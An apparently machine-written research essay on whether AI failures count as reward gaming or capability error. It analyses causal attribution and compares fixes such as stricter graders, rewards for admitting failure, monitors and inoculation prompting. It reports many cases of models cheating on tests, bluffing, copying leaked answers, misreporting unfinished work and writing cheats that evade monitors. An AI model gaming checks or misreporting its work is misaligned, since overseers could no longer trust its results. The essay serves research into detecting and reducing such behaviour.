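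Near the end of the paper, Hägele and colleagues split bias further, into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the designers intended. Reward gaming exploits the second gap, while the first would include most plain inability. They expect the first component and the variance to shrink towards zero as models improve, leaving the flaw in the objective as the main source of error. This is a serious argument that gaming and inability will become easier to separate over time. But calculating the split requires knowing the training objective, which is again information that usually only developers have.

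The basic decomposition into bias and variance is still useful. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change bias. A user who knows that an agent's failures are mostly variance can reasonably try again or take a vote among several attempts. This works whether the failed runs were errors or reward gaming, as long as the winner isn't chosen by a grader that the agent can exploit.

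### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Someone who thinks the categories separate cleanly could take all this as support for their view, because it suggests that the supposed overlap is an ambiguity in the word "gaming". On this view, once we say which definition we mean, every failure either meets it or doesn't, and only missing records stop us from finding out.

Distinguishing the two definitions resolves many disputes, including those in which one person is talking about a model's training and the other about its behaviour. But reward gaming and capability error still overlap, because neither definition requires that the system could have done the task. If a system had no honest solution and training rewarded it for bluffing instead, the bluff meets the training-history definition and usually the behavioural one, but it is also a capability error.

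*Confusion around the term reward hacking* recommends keeping "reward hacking" for exploiting a misspecified reward, which matches most of the technical literature. That would suit developers, who can inspect the reward. Evaluators outside the company could rarely apply the term, so they need another, such as "task gaming", for their own results.

The deleted build-cache file shows why one definition won't serve everyone. The team that lost the file has a complaint whatever caused the deletion. A customer comparing agents wants to know how often each one does such things. The developer needs training records to find out whether training rewarded the deletion before deciding what to change, and a regulator needs the same records to judge whether the developer was careless.

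| Purpose | Definition that serves it better | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting failures in new settings | Training history, because a habit that got past a grader is likely to reappear where checks are weak | Gaming that arose without a rewarded hack. For settings like those already tested, observed rates may predict better. |
| Repairing the system | Training history, because it identifies the signal to change | Whether the system has the skill to do honest work once the signal changes |
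| Comparing models from different developers | Behaviour, because every model can face the same tasks and rules | Whether a shortcut came from a flawed reward, a misunderstanding or a lack of skill |
| Holding someone accountable | Behaviour for establishing what went wrong, and training history for judging the developer's part in it | Whether the system represented what it was doing |

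## What can it mean to attribute a failure to one cause when several were needed?

Even if a developer has everything that outside evaluators usually lack, including every reward from training and an accurate measure of the system's skill at each stage, there may be no answer to whether a bluff was reward gaming or inability. The two-strategy model of bluffing shows this, because every relevant quantity in it is known. As before, p is the system's skill, and e and q are the rates at which the grader passes plain wrong answers and bluffs. With e = 0.1, p = 0.3 and q = 0.6, training favours bluffing. Either a stricter grader or more skill would have prevented this, and no further fact in the model makes the grader's leniency or the system's lack of skill the real cause.

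### Bricks and mortar

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks won't show who contributed more. Similarly, when several causes interact to produce one event, nobody can say how much of the event is due to each.

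Lewontin traced the old argument over nature and nurture to a confusion between two tasks. One is to find out which of two alternative causes produced a result, and the other is to divide a result among several causes that produced it together.

Asking whether a failure came from gaming or inability makes sense when the causes are alternatives. If a date parser fails, an investigator can find out whether it relies on stored answers or calls an outdated library function. If six of ten such failures are of one kind and four are of the other, the investigator can fairly report those counts. But the assistant in the first section's example suppressed an error message both because it couldn't find the bug and because such patches had scored well in training. Asking which cause was responsible treats them as alternatives when they acted together.

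Phenylketonuria, a disease that mainly causes intellectual disability, also has more than one necessary cause. *Educational note*, a paper on types of causes in epidemiology, explains that the disease requires both certain genes and a diet high in phenylalanine. If everyone ate that diet, genetic differences would account for all the variation in the disease, yet a change of diet could still prevent it. Lewontin complained that people took the first fact to rule out the second.

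Developers could make the same mistake about bluffing. A team that trains many systems under one loose grader will find that skill explains all the differences in bluffing, while a team that trains equally weak systems under different graders will find that the grader explains them all. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, notes that one factor may well explain more of the variation across a population, even though dividing the credit between factors makes no sense in a single case. So both teams can be right about their own systems, but neither can use its result to predict what would happen in the other's.

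### Calculating shares anyway

We can still try to calculate each cause's share of the bluffing system's failure. We measure the size of the failure as the proportion of all answers that are wrong but accepted by the grader, and we assume that training runs long enough for the system to settle on the strategy with the higher reward.

| Change | q | p | Strategy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
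| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | Bluffing | 0.60 |
| Better grader only | 0.3 | 0.3 | Honest attempts | 0.07 |
| More skill only | 0.6 | 0.8 | Honest attempts | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.8 | Honest attempts | 0.02 |

Bluffs are always wrong, so every accepted bluff is an accepted wrong answer. An honest attempt produces an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)e, which is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the weaker system and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for the stronger one.

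The two changes together remove 0.58. If the developer improves the grader first, the better grader removes 0.53 and the extra skill removes the remaining 0.05. If the developer raises skill first, the extra skill removes all 0.58 and the better grader removes nothing, because there are no bluffs left for it to catch.

Adding up what each change would achieve alone gives 1.11, almost twice the total. Such a sum can correctly exceed the total when an outcome needs several causes. *The causal pie model* borrows an example from the epidemiologist Rothman, in which a lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. If any one of them is missing, there is no light, so each is 100% responsible and the causes add up to 500%.

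Epidemiologists run into the ordering problem when they divide a disease among its risk factors. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* cites a calculation that attributed 41.2% of chronic cough to smoking and 51.2% to smoking and dust at work together. Dust therefore gets 10.0% if it comes second, whatever it would have got on its own. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, point out that the total is the same in any order, although the individual fractions can change. A common remedy is to average over all the orders. For the bluffing system this gives

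grader: (0.53 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.27, and skill: (0.05 + 0.58)/2 ≈ 0.32.

This average is the Shapley value from game theory. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies it to the steps of an agent's run. Some failures happen only if two steps both go wrong. If we test each step while the other stays wrong, each looks fully responsible, and their effects add up to about 2. If we let the agent redo the other step as well, both look irrelevant. The Shapley value gives each step half the responsibility.

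This convention favours neither cause, and its shares add up to the total improvement, so it is a reasonable way to divide credit. But it doesn't predict what any repair will do. Improving the grader produces a drop of either 0.53 or zero, not the 0.27 that the convention assigns to it.

The shares also depend on choices unrelated to how the failure arose. The table below shows the shares recalculated for the same bluffing system, changing one choice at a time.

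| Calculation | Grader's share | Skill's share |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| The better grader still passes 40% of bluffs instead of 30% | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Honest practice under the better grader also raises p to 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| The outcome is correct answers gained | 0.15 | 0.65 |

A grader that passes 40% of bluffs is only slightly worse than one that passes 30%, but the repair achieves much less because bluffing still scores higher than the 0.37 that honest attempts score. The practice row follows Ferguson and colleagues' point that diet affects stroke partly by changing blood pressure. Similarly, a better grader can reduce bluffing both directly and by building the skill that makes bluffing unnecessary. In the last row, the system goes from no correct answers to 80%, and most of that gain requires skill however good the grader is.

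Lewontin allows one exception, when effects add. Updating the library documentation prevents six of the ten date-parser failures whether or not anyone repairs the tests, so each repair prevents the same number of failures in either order. But in the bluffing system, each repair changes how many failures are left for the other to prevent.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples don't keep effects distinct from measurable factors. This is a useful warning here because, although the model has p and q, "skill" and "grader quality" in a real system are just names until someone explains how to measure them.

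### Asking about a named change

A better question is what would have happened if one particular thing had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the philosopher James Woodward's version of this idea, in which, roughly, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must alone determine X, affect Y only through X, have no cause that affects Y by another route, and leave Y's other causes unchanged. Giving patients a pill can fail this test because the act of treating them may help even if the drug does nothing.

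The effect of changing X from x′ to x, in background circumstances B, is then

Y(x, B) − Y(x′, B).

B matters because the same change can have different effects in different circumstances. Improving the grader from q = 0.6 to q = 0.3 changes the rate of accepted wrong answers by 0.07 − 0.60 = −0.53 when skill is 0.3, and by 0.02 − 0.02 = 0 when skill is 0.8. Both results are correct, and there is no further fact about how much the grader contributed on its own.

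The question also has to specify when the better grader is introduced. The figure of 0.07 applies if it is there from the start of training. If the developer instead installs it after 99% of the system's outputs have become bluffs, and it passes 30% of those bluffs, the immediate rate is about 0.30. A better grader that might have prevented the bluffing could still be slow to remove it.

Woodward's conditions also help identify comparisons that look like interventions but aren't. Luo and colleagues compared two Anthropic models on SWE-bench Pro. Claude Fable 5 had confirmed violations on 36 of the 49 tasks it passed, while Fable 5.1 had them on 4 of the 36 it passed. Of the 13 tasks that only the older model passed, it passed 12 with a violation. This suggests the violations made up for missing skill on those tasks. But the two models may differ in skill, in what their training rewarded and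 in how they treat rules. The researchers also didn't standardise network access, so we can't attribute the change to any one of these factors.

People sometimes want to know how responsible a cause was, not only whether it made a difference. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive and has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each has degree 1/6.

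N is zero for both causes of the bluffing habit, because changing either the grader or the skill would have ended it. Each cause therefore has degree 1, as does each of two rocks when it takes both to break a bottle. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, so the measure avoids the Shapley value's artificial division.

A cause has a degree of responsibility below 1 when the failure would still have happened without it. Suppose an agent copies a leaked answer and submits it to a test that accepts anything. If someone deletes the leak, the agent can still pass by submitting nonsense. If someone repairs the test instead, the copied answer still passes. An investigator who tried one repair at a time would conclude that neither problem mattered, but Chockler and Halpern's definition gives each a degree of 1/2.

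There is some evidence that the measure matches ordinary judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports an experiment on group responsibility in which a modified version of the measure predicted people's answers better than a simple counterfactual rule did. But the measure has clear limits. Suppose a porch that can hold only 999 pounds collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. Removing either load would have saved the porch, so both people get degree 1, although the first seems more responsible. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

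Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, the marksman with the loaded rifle has responsibility 1 and the others have none, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. A developer who had no reason to suspect that a grader passed 60% of bluffs would have little blame for the resulting habit of bluffing, even if the grader was decisive in causing it. Chockler and Halpern note that a court might instead consider what someone should have known.

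### Questions an investigator can test

These ideas turn "gaming or inability?" into several questions, each about one change. They differ a lot in who can answer them.

| Would the behaviour survive... | Test | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| a better grader? | Retrain from the same starting point with only the grader changed | The earlier checkpoint, the training set-up and enough computing power |
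| more information? | Supply the missing document or fact and run the task again | Ordinary use of the model |
| more skill? | Train the model on correct worked examples, then test it under the original conditions | The model's weights or a fine-tuning service |
| removal of the shortcut? | Seal the shortcut and run the task again | Control of the test environment |
| a changed belief about the grader? | Give two copies of the model opposite beliefs and compare them | Fine-tuning of both copies |

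Usually only developers can test a better grader, but anyone who knows what information is missing can supply it. Skill is the hardest factor to change on its own, because extra training may also change the model's habits. Comparing weaker and stronger models is easier but less informative. *SpecBench* measured capability by scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and two models with different scores will usually differ in their training too.

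Removing a shortcut is the most practical test for outsiders, and it showed that Claude Opus 4.8 could do many of the tasks whose answers it had copied. The test can also show that a model lacked the ability to do a task. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to recover the text of a scrolling news ticker from a video. It found a file with the correct text, but still extracted frames and tried to read them. Its reconstruction had a similarity of 0.368 to the correct text, where passing required 0.85. The agent then submitted the text from the file and got full reward. Without the file, its reconstruction would have failed. It's less clear whether better video skills would have prevented the copying, since the agent had read the answer before it started work.

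Some passes can't be attributed to the shortcut or to real skill alone, because they needed both. In an audit of 500 passes, *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, then found the task's solution on GitHub. In this and three similar cases, the agent carried out the procedure itself but succeeded only because of leaked information.

Investigators also have to check that the shortcut is gone. Luo and colleagues found that after a patch blocked the recorded exploit, agents could still reach the same protected information by another route. They therefore replay the old exploit and let agents make fresh attempts.

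Changing a model's belief about its grader tests for reward-seeking, but it could leave a learned heuristic unchanged. Like the pill, the method also has a side effect. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of an early o3 checkpoint on documents about graders and honesty. Both copies then broke their promises much less often than before, whichever preference the documents described. The researchers suspect the documents simply made honesty more prominent. Comparing the two copies with each other, instead of with the original, largely avoids this problem.

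To find out what caused a failure in one particular run, an investigator has to restart the run from the relevant moment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that only happened alongside the failure. They want researchers to continue the same agent from the same saved state, changing only the part of its history that supposedly mattered.

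Even restoring a saved state may not reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 states in an environment where tools failed at random and a fixed program, not a language model, chose the actions. Restored copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed the differences. The final grades were the same throughout, so a researcher who checked only the grades would have missed the problem. Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on a company's servers, in which case the researcher needs many runs of each version.

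### When a single label is enough

One objection is that a developer with thousands of failures can't run five experiments on each, and needs a single label per failure to decide which team should handle it. Researchers often design their tests around a single label too. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes benchmarks that require identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step in a failed run. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which studies agents that navigate by following instructions, attributes each failure to the earliest error that caused it. Such rules are consistent and easy to apply, which matters more than philosophical accuracy when assigning failures to teams.

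A single label is harmless when one change removes the failure and no other does. Suppose the loose grader passes 90% of bluffs instead of 60%. Making it strict still ends the bluffing, but raising skill to 0.8 doesn't, because honest attempts would then pass only 82% of the time. If this is labeled a grader problem, it goes to the only team that can solve it. The label depends on which changes are available, though. If the developer could raise skill to 0.9, honest attempts would pass 91% of the time, and that would end the bluffing too.

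When either change would work, as in the original example, the label itself may do little harm, since either team could end the bluffing, but people can draw false conclusions from it. They may take "reward gaming" to mean that the system could have done the task, though its honest attempts succeed only 30% of the time, or "capability error" to mean that the grader was sound, though it passes 60% of bluffs. Totals are even more misleading. If two companies each had the same 100 failures of this kind, one could report 100 cases of gaming and the other none, without either having made a factual mistake.

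A developer can avoid most of this by assigning each failure to one team and recording separately which changes were tested and what effect each had. The news-ticker failure could go to whoever maintains the test environment, with a note that the agent's own reconstruction scored 0.368 and will still fail once the answer file is removed.

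## Which fixes work when a failure has both causes?

Most repairs, such as deleting the news-ticker agent's answer file, remove only one of a failure's two causes. How the system behaves afterwards depends on the other cause.

### Better graders

In the two-strategy model, a good repair to the grader can appear to make performance worse. When the system's skill p is 0.3 and the grader passes 60% of bluffs, training leads the system to bluff every time. The grader then passes 60% of its answers, none of them correct. Under a stricter grader that passes 30% of bluffs, training leads the system to make honest attempts instead. Now 30% of its answers are correct, another 7% are wrong but accepted, and the grader rejects the remaining 63%. A team that watched only the pass rate would see it fall from 60% to 37% and think the repair had done harm, when it had actually exposed the system's existing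 lack of skill.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes, one of which let a program return an object that counts as equal to anything. By around step 180, about 40% of the model's programs were cheating, and the researchers continued training from that point with several different graders. When they based the reward on complete tests, cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. Sound solutions rose towards 49%, about the highest pass rate the model had reached before cheating took over, but roughly half of its programs still did not solve the problem.

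Accurate grading suppressed the model's tendency to cheat but did not erase it. When the flawed tests returned after 80 steps of accurate grading, cheating reached 25% of programs within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Throughout the accurate grading, the model could still explain that a cheating program was wrong, that the flawed tests would pass it, and why.

Partial repairs were much less useful. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes, the model moved to the third. Sixty steps later, between 49% and 61% of its programs exploited the remaining loophole, depending on which one it was. That was more than the combined share that exploited the three loopholes when the repair began. But cheating was already rising, and it would have reached about 65% without the repair.

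Hardening the test environment can work well even without retraining. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of tests for tool-using agents, hardening cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while task success stayed at about 83%. Protecting the evaluation code helped most, followed by restricting file access. The agents apparently didn't need the exploits for many of their successes, so fixing the grader's side was nearly enough in this case.

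### More capability

Easier problems are a good way to test how skill affects cheating, because they raise the chance of success without changing the model or the grader. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. On problems that it initially solved 20% of the time, the model learned to cheat in every run. On an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, it learned to cheat in 60% of runs, and cheating took hold about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easier runs changed little, so the easier problems probably did more than delay the cheating. In *SimHack*, putting easy problems before hard ones made the cheating worse, perhaps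 because those runs eventually reached the hard problems.

Training a system to be more capable doesn't change the grader, so bluffing still earns more reward than honest work on tasks that are hard enough. Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of tasks at difficulty level 1, and its success rate falls by 10 points with each further level. If the grader passes 60% of bluffs, bluffing earns more when the chance of success is below about 56%. The system therefore works honestly up to level 3 and bluffs from level 4. If training adds 20 points at every level, bluffing starts at level 6 instead. If users then give the system tasks that are two levels harder, it will bluff as much as before.

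Something like this seems to have happened between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. According to the Redwood Research essay, Opus 4.5 tended to declare large jobs finished as it neared the end of its 200,000-token context window, the amount of text it could take in at once. Opus 4.6 did this less severely, and typically only after about 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. Greenblatt still found such problems more common near the limits of what the models could do, and guessed that this would continue.

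Results across tasks of different lengths fit the same pattern. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, exploits were rare on chains of one or two steps and rose sharply at five. *SpecBench*'s gap narrowed in stronger models but widened on larger tasks, and *EvilGenie*'s falling rates could reflect a move to harder problems. The *EvalSafetyGap* survey draws no general conclusion about scale from comparisons between models, and warns against pooling different kinds of gaming into one rate. That caution is reasonable, but the evidence fits a boundary that moves to harder tasks better than a problem that disappears.

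### Paying for honest failure

If a grader gives nothing for an admission of failure, a stuck system scores best by bluffing. Suppose the designers award 1 point for a pass and *a* points for an accurate statement that the task isn't done. If a fraction *q* of bluffs pass, a system whose attempt has failed averages *q* points by bluffing and gets *a* by admitting failure, so admission scores higher when *a* > *q*. The reward for admission must therefore be larger when the grader is lenient. It must exceed 0.6 if 60% of bluffs pass, but only 0.3 if 30% do.

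This repair acts on both causes. It removes the advantage of bluffing, and it lets a system that lacks the necessary skill score honestly by admitting that it can't do the task. The developer can also use these admissions to see where skill is missing, though they don't supply it.

The system can game this reward too, by giving up too early. Let c be the cost of trying, for instance because training penalises long answers. Giving up at once earns a, while trying first and admitting any failure earns p + (1 − p)a − c. Trying is therefore better when

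p(1 − a) > c.

With c at 0.1 and a at 0.35, the system gives up on tasks where its chance of success is below about 15%. With a at 0.65, it gives up below about 29%, and with a at 0.9 it never gains by trying. A better grader therefore also helps here, because it lets the designers offer a smaller reward for honesty. The calculation assumes that the system recognises its own failures, which current models don't do reliably.

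Some models rewarded for declining factual questions also gave up too early, though in one study, penalizing needless refusals helped.

Agents on long jobs can earn such a reward in subtler ways. In the Redwood Research essay, agents described unfinished parts as future work or as documented limitations. Some added a limitations section that didn't make clear they had skipped part of the task. A grader that rewarded any mention of a limitation would reward all of this. To avoid that, it would have to reward only specific statements, such as which function is unfinished, and check them against the work.

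### Training against the habit

In December 2025, Wong and colleagues released an earlier version of their environment as an open benchmark and used it to compare ways of training a model not to overwrite its tests. Before training, Qwen3-4B overwrote its tests, or tried to, 0.09% of the time. Within 80 to 100 training steps, the model had learned to cheat in every run, and in later evaluation it cheated on 79% of problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem and overwrote the tests anyway, which lack of skill can't explain.

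Most of the methods used a monitor to flag cheating during training. Penalty methods subtracted points from flagged answers, while screening methods left those answers out of the training update. One monitor was perfect, with access to the complete tests. Two more realistic ones were a probe that read the model's internal activity and an AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each method had three runs.

| Method | Gaming after training | Task performance |
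|---|---|---|
| Penalty, perfect monitor | About 0% | Better than training with no loophole |
| Screening, perfect monitor | 0.9% | Better than training with no loophole |
| Penalty, probe | 0% | Better than with the AI judge |
| Screening, probe | One of three runs learned to cheat | Better than with the AI judge |
| Penalty, AI judge | Reduced | Clearly worse |
| Screening, AI judge | Two of three runs learned to cheat | Clearly worse |
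| Inoculation prompting | Low in some runs, almost fully learned in others | Often worse |

No developer has a perfect monitor, but those runs show that one change to the reward can end the cheating and let the skill develop. The models then outperformed one trained with no loophole, which surprised the researchers, and the reason is less clear. Screening was slightly weaker because it let through correct solutions that also overwrote the tests, and that behaviour became increasingly common.

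With a less accurate monitor, success depends partly on skill. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, passing the tests earned another 3, and the penalty was 3. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are

cheat: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8
correct answer: 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 3.2
wrong answer: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−2.5) = 0.2.

Honest attempts then earn more than cheating only if the model solves more than 20% of the problems, about the share Qwen3-4B solved before training. In one of the three runs with such a monitor, the model learned to cheat. The same monitor should work better with a more skilled model or easier problems.

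In the later experiments, Wong and colleagues ran each method ten times, trained for twice as many steps, and used a probe that had not been trained on this loophole. The results were less encouraging. Simple penalties from the probe or an AI judge failed in most runs, partly because models can learn to write cheats that a monitor misses.

More sensitive monitors, stronger judges and easier problems helped in two other settings. One was a medical chat in which the model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician and 0.5 for endorsing a patient's mistaken suggestion. Endorsing the mistake was therefore worthwhile only when the model was unlikely to find the right answer. The improved methods cut this behaviour by about 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of accuracy. In the other setting, models padded short biographies with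 invented facts. The improved judge fully suppressed this, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9 percentage points. The researchers conclude that no method fully removed gaming without some loss of performance.

These results come from one small model, and other models may respond differently. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training two larger models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, on examples of some exploits and testing them on others. Both models found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen used fewer than 5%.

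### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting, the last method in the table, means asking for the unwanted behaviour during training. Developers might tell the model that passing the tests is all that matters and that exploiting them is fine. The aim is for the model to learn to cheat when asked instead of by default. The developers remove the request before release. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

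The effect of inoculation on gaming varied a lot between the Qwen3-4B runs, and the prompt that protected best against cheating also harmed task performance the most. This may be because a model that cheats on request throughout training gets little practice at doing the task. Inoculation can therefore remove the habit of cheating but leave the model without the skill to do the task properly.

Developers also use inoculation prompting to stop gaming from spreading into other bad behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on coding problems with incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat became more willing to do things like framing a colleague for misconduct. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on these wider tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Training the models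 beforehand on about 56,000 documents containing the same message made things worse, even though the models said they agreed with it. The paper also cites another team that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

The behaviour can also return when something in a prompt resembles the training prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that this can happen even in models that look fully aligned on standard tests. Africa and Holmes trained a model on reckless sports advice using one version of the method. When they typed the training prompt back in, 32% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They reduced this to 0.1% by replacing the English prompt with a new token that users can't type, but the change worked only partly against hardcoded test answers and failed against sycophancy.

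Inoculation can also suppress behaviour that the developer wants. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites one such case and notes that discarding every example with an unwanted trait also loses useful training signal. Both problems matter for outputs that are part honest work and part bluff.

### Patching one behaviour

Telling a model not to cheat is the easiest fix, but it helps only somewhat. Roth and colleagues found that models still took shortcuts in games when the prompt explicitly forbade it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), prohibitions during training delayed and reduced cheating in four models but didn't prevent it. One of these models could identify the tricks as cheating, yet described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

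Training on examples close to the failure can also make a fix look more successful than it is. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used tests in which Claude could do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer, to achieve a goal. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Adding the assistant's ethical reasoning to the examples reduced it to about 3%, and more data reduced it to about 1%. But training on scenarios so close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits.

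A very different dataset, in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, generalised better. It matched the near-copies' improvement in the test score with one twenty-eighth of the data, and it produced the best result on a separate audit.

This study didn't examine reward gaming, and the models were plainly able to refuse blackmail. The lesson about narrow patches probably still applies, since a model trained never to overwrite one test function may learn little about avoiding other shortcuts. But Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their broader training would stop a model from learning to game an environment that rewards gaming, so the developer still has to repair the reward.

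### When the visible gaming is gone

Kutasov and colleagues call training on near-copies risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Gaming is fairly easy to notice now because it turns up on tasks that people can check. Some people also worry that if developers remove it, systems may seem trustworthy while still lacking the skill for the hardest work. Their honest mistakes would then look right both to people and to the systems themselves. This would matter most if people handed AI safety research over to AI systems, because many errors in that research would be hard to check.

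Some evidence suggests that patching can make failures less visible. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes models that searched for loopholes in simulated rules, including rules for drug patents and credit cards, while successive patches closed the ones they found. Over 100 rounds, later exploits often kept the same mechanism but looked subtler, because many patches changed the visible wording but not the underlying reward. Since these failures were exploits, the result supports the concern that patching hides gaming more directly than the concern that it hides honest error.

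The two-strategy model suggests that removing gaming is still worthwhile. The stricter grader reduced accepted wrong answers from 60% to 7% of all answers. About one in five accepted answers was still wrong, and those errors may be harder to spot because they came from real attempts. But leaving the bluffs in place wouldn't have exposed those errors, because a developer can't learn which tasks a system can do if it always bluffs.

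Honest reports should also make review more effective. Greenblatt found that a separate copy of the model could assess fairly simple work reasonably well, but that misleading write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers an agent had achieved something it hadn't. Independent attempts can also help because honest errors, unlike bluffs, don't all lean toward what the grader favours.

This advantage can disappear if training continues. An honest mistake that passes the grader gets the same reward as a correct answer, so training can turn a common mistake into a habit that exploits the grader. This is most worrying on tasks where even experts disagree about the answer. In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problems in the essay would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought it very likely that similar ones would remain on tasks that are very hard to check.

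### An order of work

A developer who doesn't know which cause dominates can start with the fixes that help reveal it. Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar routine. They form a hypothesis about the cause, test it (for instance by training with and without a suspect environment), and judge possible fixes on a held-out evaluation.

1. Check that the apparent gaming is real. EleutherAI compared flawed checkers with a secure one on about 750 coding problems, and many of the "hacks" in one training run were honest programs with bugs that weak tests had missed.
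2. Close the loophole and rerun the existing model before retraining it. If honest solutions appear, the model had the skill and the grader was the main problem. If the model fails openly, it probably also needs more skill or information, although a strong habit can hide skill that it has.
3. Retrain with the repaired grader, preferably from a checkpoint saved before the habit formed. A model that has already learned to cheat may return to it quickly if another loophole appears.
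4. Where the model still fails, supply missing information, easier practice problems or correct worked examples. Check the reasoning in those examples as well as the answers, since GPT-4o-mini learned to special-case tests from honest programs. Pay slightly more for an accurate admission of failure than a bluff would earn, and penalise needless giving up.
5. Add monitors, and perhaps inoculation prompting, to guard against loopholes that nobody has found. Measure task performance at the same time, because both can reduce it.
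6. Test the new model on harder tasks and on tasks unlike those used for the repair, including a few with deliberate loopholes. Have people check a sample of the answers that pass, because the pass rate alone can fall when the repair has worked and rise when it hasn't.
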